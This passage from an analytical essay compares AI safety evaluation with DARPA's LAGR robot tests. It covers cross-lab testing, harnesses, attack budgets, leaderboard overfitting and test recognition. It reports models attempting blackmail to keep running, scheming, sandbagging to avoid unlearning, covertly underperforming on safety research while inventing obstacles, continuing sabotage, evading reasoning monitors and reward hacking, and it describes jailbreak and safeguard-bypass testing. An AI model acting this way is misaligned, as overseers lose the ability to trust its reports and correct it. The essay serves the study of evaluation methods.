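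LAGR's tests didn't perfectly match deployment, since a person freed robots that got stuck and an army would want robots to travel further than 200 metres. But people who test AI models have no such natural setting to copy.

### One set of weights in many products

The same weights may answer homework questions in a chat window, sort invoices for a company, and write and run code for hours on a programmer's computer. Each product has its own harness, tools and filters, and its own budget for how much the model may write or how many attempts it may make. The users differ too. Most would never ask for anything dangerous, but a few try persistently. Five harnesses, four sets of tools, three filter settings, three budgets and five groups of users make 900 combinations, far more than anyone will test.

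In the notation used earlier, a developer's overall failure rate is an average over its settings d,

F = Σ_d w_d F(m, s, t, d),

where w_d is the share of use that takes place in setting d. These weights can decide which of two measures is better. Suppose measure P fails in 1% of chat cases and 10% of cases where the model acts as an agent, while measure Q fails in 3% and 5%. If 90% of use is chat, P is better, with 1.9% against 3.2%. If half of it is, Q is better, with 4.0% against 5.5%. The two are level when agents account for about 29% of use. A test that used only a chat window would pick P every time.

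### Two labs test each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which then powered ChatGPT. Anthropic tested those four OpenAI models alongside its own two. It left out o3-pro because that model was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports", according to its report, as quoted by VentureBeat. An API is the connection through which other programs use a model. The two Claude models, as well as o3 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which can work through a problem in writing before they answer.

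Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI's report doesn't list them, but Techzine (2025) describes temporary API access with looser security filters. The results therefore describe what the models had learned in training. They are poor evidence of how safe either product was for ordinary customers, whose requests also passed through the filters.

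OpenAI's tests fell into four groups. One group checked whether a model follows its system prompt when a user tries to override it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores for keeping a password secret, and the Claude models did best when the user's requests conflicted with the system prompt.

OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get around a model's safety training, with 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each. An automatic grader marked the answers. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker. After reading the failures, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the gap between the Claude models and o3 to grader errors. The grader tended to mark tactful redirections as failures, and such errors were more common for the Claude models.

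On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. On one of these tests, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more false ones.

The last group of tests measured scheming, such as breaking a promise to a supervisor or claiming to have finished an impossible task. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research built 13 tasks in which a model could gain by scheming, and OpenAI ran each task 100 times. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Opus 4 and o4-mini did poorly, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off.

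Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations and staged dilemmas. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, describes an AI investigator that examined each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each. Other Claude-based agents generated thousands of conversations, and Anthropic's staff built scenarios by hand in which a model could leak documents or blackmail someone.

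o3 behaved better than Opus 4 on most of these measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much readier than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drugs, bioweapons and terrorist attacks. All the models were sometimes sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, to the point of confirming a user's delusions. All of them would also attempt blackmail to keep themselves running if a scenario gave them a strong enough reason and an easy opportunity.

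A result from SHADE-Arena, a test of subtle sabotage, supports the warning from Bowen and colleagues that a less able model can look safer than it is. The Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, but mainly because they were better at long tasks in general. After allowing for that, o4-mini was relatively effective at sabotage.

### Why the scores were hard to compare

Neither lab offered the results as a ranking. OpenAI said it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because each company knew its own models better and had different access to the other's. Anthropic's tests mostly used a text-based harness that didn't follow OpenAI's advice for its API, which may have made OpenAI's reasoning models perform worse. Some tests also depended on a feature that OpenAI doesn't offer to outsiders. Anthropic used Claude models for much of the summarising and scoring, including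 for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's tests had a bias, probably against its own models. To test conflicts between system prompt and user, OpenAI took prompts that people had found to work against particular OpenAI models and replayed them word for word on Claude. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of all prompts, but on unrelated ones. Attackers try 1,000 prompts on the first model and keep the 100 that work. The first model fails on all 100 of those prompts, while the second fails on about ten.

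The real bias was surely smaller, because models share many weaknesses and a lab trains its later models on the failures it finds. The researchers had also developed most of the scheming tasks against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The two companies' models performed almost the same on those tasks, and if the bias mattered, that result would make Claude look slightly better than it was.

Two of OpenAI's choices made the comparison fairer but less realistic. In one test, the system prompt contained instructions to act as a maths tutor and not give away the answer. OpenAI's API also lets a business put such rules in a separate developer message. With that message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, but OpenAI left it out of the comparison because Claude had no equivalent, even though a business building a tutor on GPT-4.1 could have used it. OpenAI also barred web searches from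 the factual tests, and says that one of those tests becomes almost trivial for current models with browsing switched on. LAGR didn't have this conflict between fairness and realism, because the shared robot was also the one that had to cross the field.

### Attempts at a second round

*OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic both wanted the labs to test each other's models more. In 2026 the two companies came close to a deal to do so, which The Information first reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A short Chinese account, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's released models, but not to unreleased ones,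 and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

The companies abandoned the deal after it reached the contract stage, for reasons nobody has made public. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests two obstacles. A rival that can query a model can use the answers to train a cheaper copy. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing of a danger, that warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. These explanations are informed guesses, but both obstacles would apply to almost any pair of competing labs.

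Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were working together on safety, but no second round of cross-testing appears to have followed. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that the labs have instead turned to outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including Apollo and METR, which measures what AI agents can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Evaluators inside a company can see how it runs its models in practice, but comparing companies would require the same evaluators to run the same tests at each one.

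### Matching the harness to the claim

In May 2026 OpenAI published guidance for outside evaluators that separates three kinds of claim and recommends a different harness for each. The last column of the table applies them to a contest between labs.

| Claim | Recommended harness | Use in comparing labs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: what a system can do at its best | The strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use | Estimating the harm a model could do if its safeguards failed |
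| Controlled comparison: one system does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | Ranking safety measures under equal conditions |
| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards hold against a given attacker | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack by that attacker | Finding out whether a measure survives a determined opponent |

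LAGR tested teams under equal conditions and still measured each at its best, because every team had months to get the most out of the same robot. With AI models these two aims can conflict, because a shared harness may lack a feature that one model needs. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long hacking exercises when its harness condensed the earlier part of the session and kept the important information. Testing it in a shared harness without this feature would have understated its ability. Testers could reduce the conflict as LAGR did, by giving every lab the harness well in advance and keeping only the test cases secret.

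OpenAI suggests its own open-source program, Codex CLI, as one possible shared harness for coding agents, but a harness built by one of the competing labs probably suits that lab's models best. OpenAI's guidance cites a test on which switching to Anthropic's Claude Code changed both the scores and the costs. It would be better to use a harness from a neutral group, or to use several harnesses and report the results for each separately. METR uses a small set of reusable harnesses. When it moved to new testing software, it tested the models again, for much the same reason that testers would run an old and a new baseline side by side.

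In the LAGR tests, obstacles such as trees stayed in place whichever program drove the robot, but people attacking an AI system change tactics to suit its safeguards. Giving every safety measure the same hostile prompts can therefore be unfair, because prompts developed against one measure may be easy for another to block. It would probably be fairer to test each measure with the same number of skilled attackers, the same hours and the same computing power, and let the attackers adapt.

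Testers also need to be as skilled as the attackers a safeguard will face in deployment. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. A test with simpler attacks could have supported only a claim about less skilled attackers. But a test that allows far more effort than real attackers would spend makes a safeguard look worse than it is.

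OpenAI's guidance doesn't specify how to test a model's propensities, the harmful things it tends to do without being asked. Much of the 2025 exercise concerned these propensities, so labs still have no agreed test harness for the hardest part of comparing them.

### Budgets and shortcuts

The token budget alone can change a result considerably. UK AISI tested models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. A score from such a test is a lower limit on what the model can do. If two labs used different budgets, their scores would not be comparable even if everything else matched.

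Budgets affect safeguards in a similar way, because an attacker can try again. If a safeguard fails on a share f of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

Two safeguards with failure rates of 1% and 0.1% differ by less than one percentage point on a single attempt. After 100 attempts, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting past the first and a 10% chance of getting past the second. After 1,000 attempts, the chances are almost 100% and 63%. The gap therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. OpenAI recommends also considering the expected cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the failure rate. At $2 an attempt, this is $200 for the first safeguard and $2,000 for the second, whatever the attacker's budget. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attack that fails once will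 often fail again, so these figures overstate what an attacker can achieve by repetition alone.

A model can also earn a score without doing the task. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. GPT-5.4 seemed to have a horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of its successes came from reward hacking (exploiting shortcuts in the task or the scoring).

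A LAGR robot had to physically reach the goal, so its time was hard to fake. In a contest between AI labs, people would have to review every lab's results with equal care. If they read only one lab's transcripts, the other labs would keep any credit their models earned by taking shortcuts.

### Changing the answer format

Even identical weights and prompts don't guarantee identical scores. In late 2024, government AI institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same school mathematics problems on the same model with the same style of prompt, and got different results. They traced the differences to how their software read the answers and how much it let the model write.

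That case prompted the research described in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an account by the researcher behind *Safety Under Scaffolding*. One experiment gave five leading models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The first three rows below show the share of safe answers on safety tests, and the last two are controls that measure knowledge.

| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Change |
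|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| BBQ (social bias) | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

The researcher found this by accident while studying harnesses. One harness, which split each task into pieces for separate calls to the model, seemed to make the models 7.3 points less safe. It turned out to be dropping the list of possible answers, and passing the options along recovered 40% to 89% of the loss. The researcher then designed a second experiment to confirm the format effect and registered in advance 18 checks that could have counted against it. Fifteen passed fully and three passed in part.

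The design is careful, but the controls are weaker than they look. They are meant to show that open-ended answers weren't simply marked more leniently, but open-ended questions also remove the chance of a lucky guess, which lowers scores and could hide some leniency. Suppose the test of facts about AI had four options per question and the models guessed whenever they didn't know the answer. A score of 77% would then mean they knew about 69% of the answers. They scored 76% without the options, so the marking may have been about seven points too lenient. The same calculation for MMLU gives 81% known and 76% scored, which suggests the marking was too strict. Seven points of leniency could account for the whole change on TruthfulQA, but for less than half of the change on the other two safety tests.

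There is also a conflict of interest, which the researcher discloses. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the testing software, was one of the six models in the wider study, and ranked safest. Leaving it out didn't change the main conclusions.

The differences between models shrank when the test setting changed, which is the most awkward finding for comparing labs. On BBQ, scores were spread over 8.4 points in the multiple-choice format but less than 2.5 in the open-ended format, which is closer to how people talk to a chatbot. A ranking based on multiple choice would have reported differences that almost disappear in open-ended answers. On the sycophancy test, the task-splitting harness lowered Opus's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%, cutting Opus's lead from 38 points to about two. The average over all six models rose by only about two points, which hid both changes.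 These tests cover fairly mild failings, and nobody seems to have checked whether tests for more serious dangers are as sensitive to the test setting.

### Models that recognise a test

A LAGR program could have worked out from its GPS receiver that it was at Fort Belvoir, but this would have given it no advantage, because it was designed to reach the goal quickly whether or not it was being tested. An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. It may also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, for instance if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions.

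There were signs of both in the 2025 exercise. OpenAI published part of o3's written reasoning from a task in which a high score would supposedly lead to unlearning, or training that removes an ability. The model planned to get some answers wrong so that it would score exactly 50%. Researchers disagree about whether such behaviour in o3 reflects a wish to be deployed or confusion over its instructions. In other tasks, o3's and Opus 4's reasoning included remarks that the situation might be a test.

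Apollo later tried a similar test on GPT-5.5, suggesting to the model that high scores might trigger unlearning or block its release. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. The threat of consequences probably gave the test away. It is reassuring that the model didn't sandbag, but models have an obvious reason to answer honestly when they suspect their honesty is being tested.

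UK AISI met the same difficulty when it tested for sabotage. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers four Claude models in 297 scenarios, in which each model worked as a research agent inside an AI company. None of them started to sabotage the research on its own. In a second test, UK AISI gave each model the record of a sabotage attempt already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

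All four models could reliably distinguish the institute's scenarios from records of real use when asked. The institute therefore can't rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being tested. This doesn't invalidate the results, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, but it makes the absence of spontaneous sabotage less reassuring. The institute also warns that its scenarios cover only a limited range of misbehaviour.

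Newer models haven't made this easier. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report issued with those models. The card records more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Underperformance can happen in ordinary work too. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that, on matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. The model didn't admit to holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the finding in *AI #194*.

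### How spotting tests can raise a safety score

Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test cases as tests. It fails on a share f_r of those and on a share f_u of the cases it doesn't recognise. Its measured failure rate is then

F = a f_r + (1 − a) f_u.

In real use there is no test to recognise, so the failure rate that matters is f_u, assuming the model never mistakes a real user for a tester. A safety measure can lower F by lowering f_u or by raising a, but only lowering f_u reduces failures in real use. In the invented figures below, measure X only makes the model better at spotting tests, while measure Y makes it behave better when it hasn't spotted one.

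| | Baseline | Measure X | Measure Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases recognised (a) | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Failures when recognised (f_r) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Failures when not recognised (f_u) | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| Measured failure rate (F) | 18.2% | 9.2% | 11.0% |
| Headroom closed in the test | – | 49% | 40% |
| Headroom closed in real use | – | 0% | 40% |

X wins the contest but doesn't help users. The lab that built it may not have cheated or even known about the problem. If a developer trains a model on artificial dangerous requests and rewards it for refusing them, the model might learn to refuse dangerous requests, or it might learn to be careful when a request looks artificial, and both behaviors earn the same reward in training. Comparing X with the baseline doesn't show which behavior the model learned. Keeping the prompts secret doesn't either, because X works on any new prompt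 that looks like a test.

Recognizing a test can also make a model's measured failure rate too high, because the model may treat the scenario as a game and do things it would refuse to do in a real situation.

### How testers check for it

The most direct check is to read the model's reasoning for remarks about being in a test, as Apollo did. OpenAI has given Apollo and METR access to reasoning records for this purpose since GPT-5. The check works only if the model writes down what it suspects, and some models are less open than others. In the 2025 exercise, o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided the language of deception when it deceived. A safety measure that taught a model to stop mentioning tests would pass this check without making the model less aware of them.

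Evaluators who read only what a model tells its user would miss more sabotage. UK AISI looked at cases where the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. In 65% of Mythos Preview's cases, the reasoning revealed the sabotage while the output presented the work as harmless. This happened in 5% to 8% of cases for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Testers could also adapt UK AISI's sorting task to compare safety measures. They would ask the model to separate test transcripts from real ones, once without the safety measure and once with it. If half of the transcripts were real, guessing would score 50%. If the measure raised the score from 60% to 90%, any fall in the failure rate would be suspect, because the model might be behaving better only when it recognises a test. The higher score wouldn't prove the gain was false, since a measure might improve a model's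 judgement in general.

A difference in failure rates between test cases where the model voiced suspicion and those where it didn't may not be due to the suspicion, because the two groups differ in other ways. The cases that look staged may also be the most extreme ones, which a model would refuse even if it suspected nothing.

Paired cases avoid this. Testers write two versions of the same task, one plainly artificial and one that looks like ordinary work, and run the baseline and each safety measure on both. In the example above, X's advantage would disappear on realistic cases that the model couldn't recognise as tests, while Y would still cut failures from 20% to 12%. OpenAI applied the same principle to GPT-6 Astra by matching the coding tasks and changing only their stated purpose. However, a measure like X may also help the model recognise more realistic tests, so the testers would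 have to confirm, perhaps with the sorting task, that the realistic versions pass for ordinary work.

Writing convincing test cases is a research problem. Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, described on the company's *Alignment Science Blog*, uses AI agents to build test environments for other models, and a January 2026 version added measures to make the environments more realistic. Real conversations would be even more convincing, but they contain users' private information, and only the company that runs the service has them.

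The company also has the best evidence of whether its test scores match its models' behavior in deployment, because it can observe both. OpenAI discovered the problem with GPT-6 Astra this way. Its staff noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles, and OpenAI measured the gap with matched tasks. An outside tester with only the scores would have had no reason to investigate.

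## Monthly tests, pass marks and shared code

Repeated tests give outsiders another way to notice that a system's behaviour has changed. LAGR teams didn't have to send new code for each of the 27 tests, although most usually did. Rerunning old code was also useful, because any change in its baseline ratio had to come from the course or from luck.

Jackel and colleagues say the results also let DARPA adjust the next test to get the most out of the teams. The testers aimed for courses that would challenge the current programs without overwhelming them, since a course that every robot finishes easily, or that none finishes, can't separate good programs from bad.

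If testers build next month's course around the leading program's weakness, that program's ratio may fall even though its team has improved it, and a worse program may overtake it. AI testers would cause the same problem if they wrote each month's prompts to defeat the leading safety measure. They could instead write half of every test to a fixed specification, rank the measures on that half, and use the other half to look for new weaknesses.

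Because DARPA shared the logs, each team could learn from about 24 runs per test, only three of them its own. Jackel and colleagues point out that no team could reasonably have collected that much data alone. A team whose robot had stopped at a bush could check whether a rival's robot had driven through it.

Some teams found that monthly tests distracted them from longer work and would have preferred more time between tests. A team that spends five months rebuilding its route planner has no improvement to show in the first four, while one that tunes its obstacle detector may gain a little every month. The problem would probably be worse for AI labs. A lab can patch a filter against last month's attacks in days, but a better training method may take half a year, so a monthly ranking would favour patches.

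### A pass mark instead of a ranking

Jackel and colleagues write that, to reach LAGR's second phase, a team had to beat the baseline by 10% on two of the last three tests of the first phase. Another account describes an average of at least 10% over all three. These rules can give different results. A team that drove at 1.15, 1.15 and 0.90 times the baseline speed would pass under the first rule but fail under the second, with an average of only 1.07. The reverse would happen to a team with 1.05, 1.05 and 1.30, which would average 1.13 but beat the 10% mark only once. The difference didn't matter, because all eight teams drove at 1.2 times the baseline speed or more.

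DARPA kept the pass mark low so that teams could try risky methods that might not fully work in time. It also fixed the mark in advance, so any number of teams could continue, from none to all eight. Jackel and colleagues say the fixed mark made teams more willing to share methods and even code.

Under the pass mark, team i continues if R_i ≥ 1.1, whatever the other teams' ratios are, so helping a rival doesn't reduce its own chance of continuing. If only the best four teams could continue, team i would need fewer than four others to have a higher ratio, and sharing good code with a rival could get team i eliminated.

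The evidence that the pass mark caused the sharing is weaker. It comes from the programme's organisers, and the teams had other reasons to share, such as using the same robot and, in many cases, needing to publish for their academic careers. Learning Locomotion, the companion programme with walking robots, could have provided a comparison. It also began with fixed pass marks. In the first phase, a robot had to walk at 1.2 cm a second and cross obstacles 4.8 cm high. But DARPA planned to cut the teams from six to three for the third phase. Jackel and colleagues wrote before that cut, so they couldn't report whether sharing declined.

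LAGR's teams still competed for prestige. DARPA shared the results with all the teams to encourage them to excel, and the last test included a session called the "petting zoo" where teams could show off what their programs did best. According to Scientific American, LeCun's team drove its robot through a crowd of spectators.

An AI pass mark could require a safety measure to close, say, half of the headroom without refusing too many harmless requests. Requiring two passes in three tests also reduces the part played by luck. If a measure has a probability p of passing one test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing at least two of three is

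3p² − 2p³.

A good measure with an 80% chance of passing a single test would have a 90% chance of passing overall, while a poor one with a 20% chance on a single test would have a 10% chance overall.

### The Best-of LAGR controller

In the second phase, DARPA suggested that every team send NIST its best software. NIST wrote a common interface that specified the format of each module's inputs and outputs, and a controller that could run any module that followed it. One team's obstacle detector could then send data to another team's route planner. NIST called this the Best-of LAGR controller, or BLAGR, and did not take part in tests 15 to 18 while building it.

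During the break, NIST also wrote a standard colour scheme for the operators' screens. Each program rated how suitable every patch of ground was for driving, but the teams had displayed these ratings in different colours. With a shared scheme, an observer could quickly see when two programs rated the same patch of grass differently.

NIST compared the combined controllers with the teams' own but gives no scores. SRI reported beating all the other teams in the final blind tests. If those teams included NIST's entry, combining the best modules did not produce the best robot. That would be unsurprising, because a planner tuned to one detector's mistakes may do badly with a detector that makes different ones.

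Combined safety measures would have the same difficulty. Suppose one lab's filter and another's monitor each stop 80% of attacks. Together they stop 96% if their misses are independent, but only 80% if they miss the same attacks. If each also wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, independently of the other, the pair blocks about 4%. Testers would have to run the two together to measure their combined performance. The nearest AI equivalent to LAGR's code sharing so far is the shared forum where the automated researchers mentioned earlier could read one another's findings.

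### How a hidden test wears out

AI testers who can't write new prompts every month will be tempted to reuse hidden ones, but each score they report reveals a little about the test.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack on public leaderboards that requires no skill. Entrants guess hidden yes-or-no labels and see their score after each attempt. An attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that got more than half the labels right, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. Each list kept matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

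The false improvement grows like √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden labels. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a leaderboard based on 4,000 labels. A rough calculation suggests that 400 random submissions would cut the error rate on a test of that size from 50% to about 43%. The error rate on fresh labels would still be 50%, because the attacker has learned only the answers to this test.

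A lab can do something similar without meaning to cheat. Suppose it tries 20 wordings of a system prompt, each with a true failure rate of 10%. If it tests each wording on 1,000 prompts and chance affects the scores independently, the best-scoring one will appear to fail about 8.2% of the time. The lab will naturally choose that wording and report that score.

The competition website Kaggle mainly limits how often people can submit and rounds the scores it shows. Blum and Hardt found that rounding to five decimal places did nothing to stop the attack. The attack works as long as scores are accurate to about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. For 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points.

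### The Ladder algorithm

Their remedy is to show a new score only when it is clearly better than the entrant's previous best. The organiser chooses a step size η (eta) and then, for each submission:

1. measures its error rate on the hidden test;
2. checks whether this is lower than the displayed score by more than η;
3. if so, rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and displays it;
4. if not, displays the old score again.

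The invented example below uses a step of one percentage point.

| Submission | Failure rate on the hidden test | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 12% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 12% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 11% |
| 4 | 10.4% | 11% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 9% |

The lab never learns that its second and fourth attempts were slight improvements, so it can't build on differences that may be luck.

The algorithm comes with a guarantee, however cleverly the entrant uses earlier scores. After t submissions, the probability that the displayed score differs by more than ε + η from the lowest true error rate so far is at most

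exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4t/η) + 1).

With a well-chosen step, the error after k submissions is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). It therefore grows very slowly with the number of submissions, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root of that number.

The guarantee is still weak at realistic sizes. For 10,000 prompts and 100 submissions, even the best step size gives a 95% margin of about 15 percentage points, which is too wide to separate failure rates of 2% and 5%. In practice the method does much better than its worst case. When Blum and Hardt adapted an attack to exploit it, the bias was no larger than chance alone would produce. They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle competition, and the ranking hardly changed. Most of the top ten in that competition were statistically indistinguishable from the winner.

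For that trial they used a version that calculates its own step. It compares the new submission with the previous best item by item, and shows the new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. Suppose a lab's old filter fails on 100 of 2,000 prompts, and a new one fixes 30 of those failures but causes 20 others. The failure rate falls from 5% to 4.5%. The standard error is about 0.35 points, so the leaderboard would show the 0.5-point gain. If the new filter had fixed 28 failures and caused 22, the gain would be 0.3 points and the leaderboard would still show 5%.

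The Ladder has a more serious drawback for safety tests, because it tracks an entrant's best submission. If a lab's newest system is worse than its last one, the displayed score doesn't change. That is fine in a prize competition, but customers use the newest system, so the testers would have to report clear declines as well.

The protection also weakens if one entrant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 analysis of the Ladder, found that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A lab that entered through ten subsidiaries could force the tester to write about ten times as many prompts.

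### A reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take a different approach, which suits a tester who has given labs a set of practice prompts. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, starts with a threshold, such as one percentage point, and a budget. For each system a lab submits, the tester:

1. measures its failure rate on the practice prompts and on the hidden ones;
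2. compares the gap between the two rates with the threshold, after adding some random noise to the threshold;
3. if the gap is smaller, reports the practice score, which the lab could have worked out for itself;
4. if the gap is larger, reports the hidden score with a little noise added, and takes one from the budget;
5. stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

A system that fails on 5.0% of practice prompts and 5.6% of hidden ones would usually get the answer 5.0%. One that fails on 2% and 6% would get roughly 6%, a sign that the lab has fitted its measure to the practice prompts. With high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen margin of the true failure rate. The number of hidden prompts needed grows roughly with the square root of the budget, so allowing four times as many warnings takes about twice as many prompts. Halving the margin takes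 about four times as many hidden prompts.

Both methods protect the test only from what labs can learn through scores. They don't help if a company can read the prompts in its server records, or if the tester gives out complete logs, as DARPA did. The tester must therefore either reveal everything about a set of prompts and retire it, or keep using the set and reveal very little.

### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

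Limiting what each score reveals doesn't help if companies can discard scores they don't like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether companies do this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

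The researchers examined data on two million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately, publish the best result and withdraw the others. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google had ten private versions on the site in early 2025, while academic laboratories had none.

To measure the benefit of private trials, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them.

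The margin of error on each of the identical copies' scores was about 20 points, so a gap of 17 points is ordinary chance variation. With the same margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high on average. The paper's simulated gains are larger but inconsistent, at about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and 50 points from 20 versions in another. Gains that large would require real differences between the versions, and part of the benefit would then be legitimate, since a company with several versions ought to release the best one.

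Companies also received unequal amounts of data, whereas every LAGR team got the same logs. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together got less than a third. Raising this data's share of a model's training examples from none to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models can overfit to the formats and topics popular on such leaderboards.

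Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the Arena and had complained that the site showed its model too rarely. But the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives. Their main recommendations, to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time, would suit a safety test. A monthly contest could be stricter and accept only one system per lab per round.

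### When the model changes between rounds

LAGR's robot stayed the same for three years, so a program's score in March was still informative in June. An AI company may replace its model within those three months, sometimes under the same product name. Singh and colleagues note that there is no guarantee that the version on the Arena's leaderboard is the one the company sells.

The Arena also drops models from the comparison. It had officially retired 47 of its 243 models, but the researchers found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of them. This can distort the ratings, which rely on indirect comparisons. If model A has been compared only with B, and B has been compared with C, the site can estimate how A compares with C. If B is dropped before it is compared with C, the site can't use it to make that estimate. A frozen baseline solves this problem because every system takes the same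 test as the baseline, whatever happens to the others.

A test score can't show whether a company has changed its product since the test. Each score should carry a date and an exact version, and lapse when the company changes the model or its safeguards. To detect unannounced changes, the tester could also send the product 300 new prompts each month. A system with a 2% failure rate would fail on about six of them. If the rate had risen to 6%, it would fail on about 18, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. When a company announces a new model, it could keep the old one available for one more round so that testers can run both on the same prompts.

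### Why a lab would take part

DARPA's teams had little choice about taking the tests, because the agency that ran them also paid for their research. AI labs earn their money from customers and can decline to take part. A lab that does take part has to commit staff time and risks a bad score.

Publicity might persuade some labs to join anyway. Suppose four labs know that their safety measures close 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the headroom, and customers assume that any lab that stays out matches the average of all the labs that stay out. If nobody takes part, customers assume 60% for every lab, so the labs at 90% and 70% gain by joining. Customers then assume 40% for the other two, so the lab at 50% joins as well. Only the lab at 30% stays out, and customers can guess that its measures are the weakest.

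Economists call this unravelling. It depends on customers knowing about the test and caring about the result, which may not be the case here. Many of the harms, such as help with a biological weapon, would fall mostly on people who aren't the lab's customers. A government or other large buyer that required the test in its contracts would come closer to DARPA's position.

Pass marks would make joining less risky, since a lab could pass without coming first. They would do less to encourage sharing than they did in LAGR, because the labs sell competing products, and a company with an unusually good filter may prefer to advertise it than share it. Sharing is more likely where one company's accident would bring stricter rules for all of them.

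### Sharing attacks without spreading them

Sharing AI test logs is riskier than sharing LAGR logs, which could show a rival where the trees were. An AI log may contain a working method for getting dangerous instructions out of a product that millions of people use, and the same method often works on several companies' models. Sending complete logs to every lab would help them all fix the problem, but it would also create more chances for someone to steal the method or carelessly leak it.

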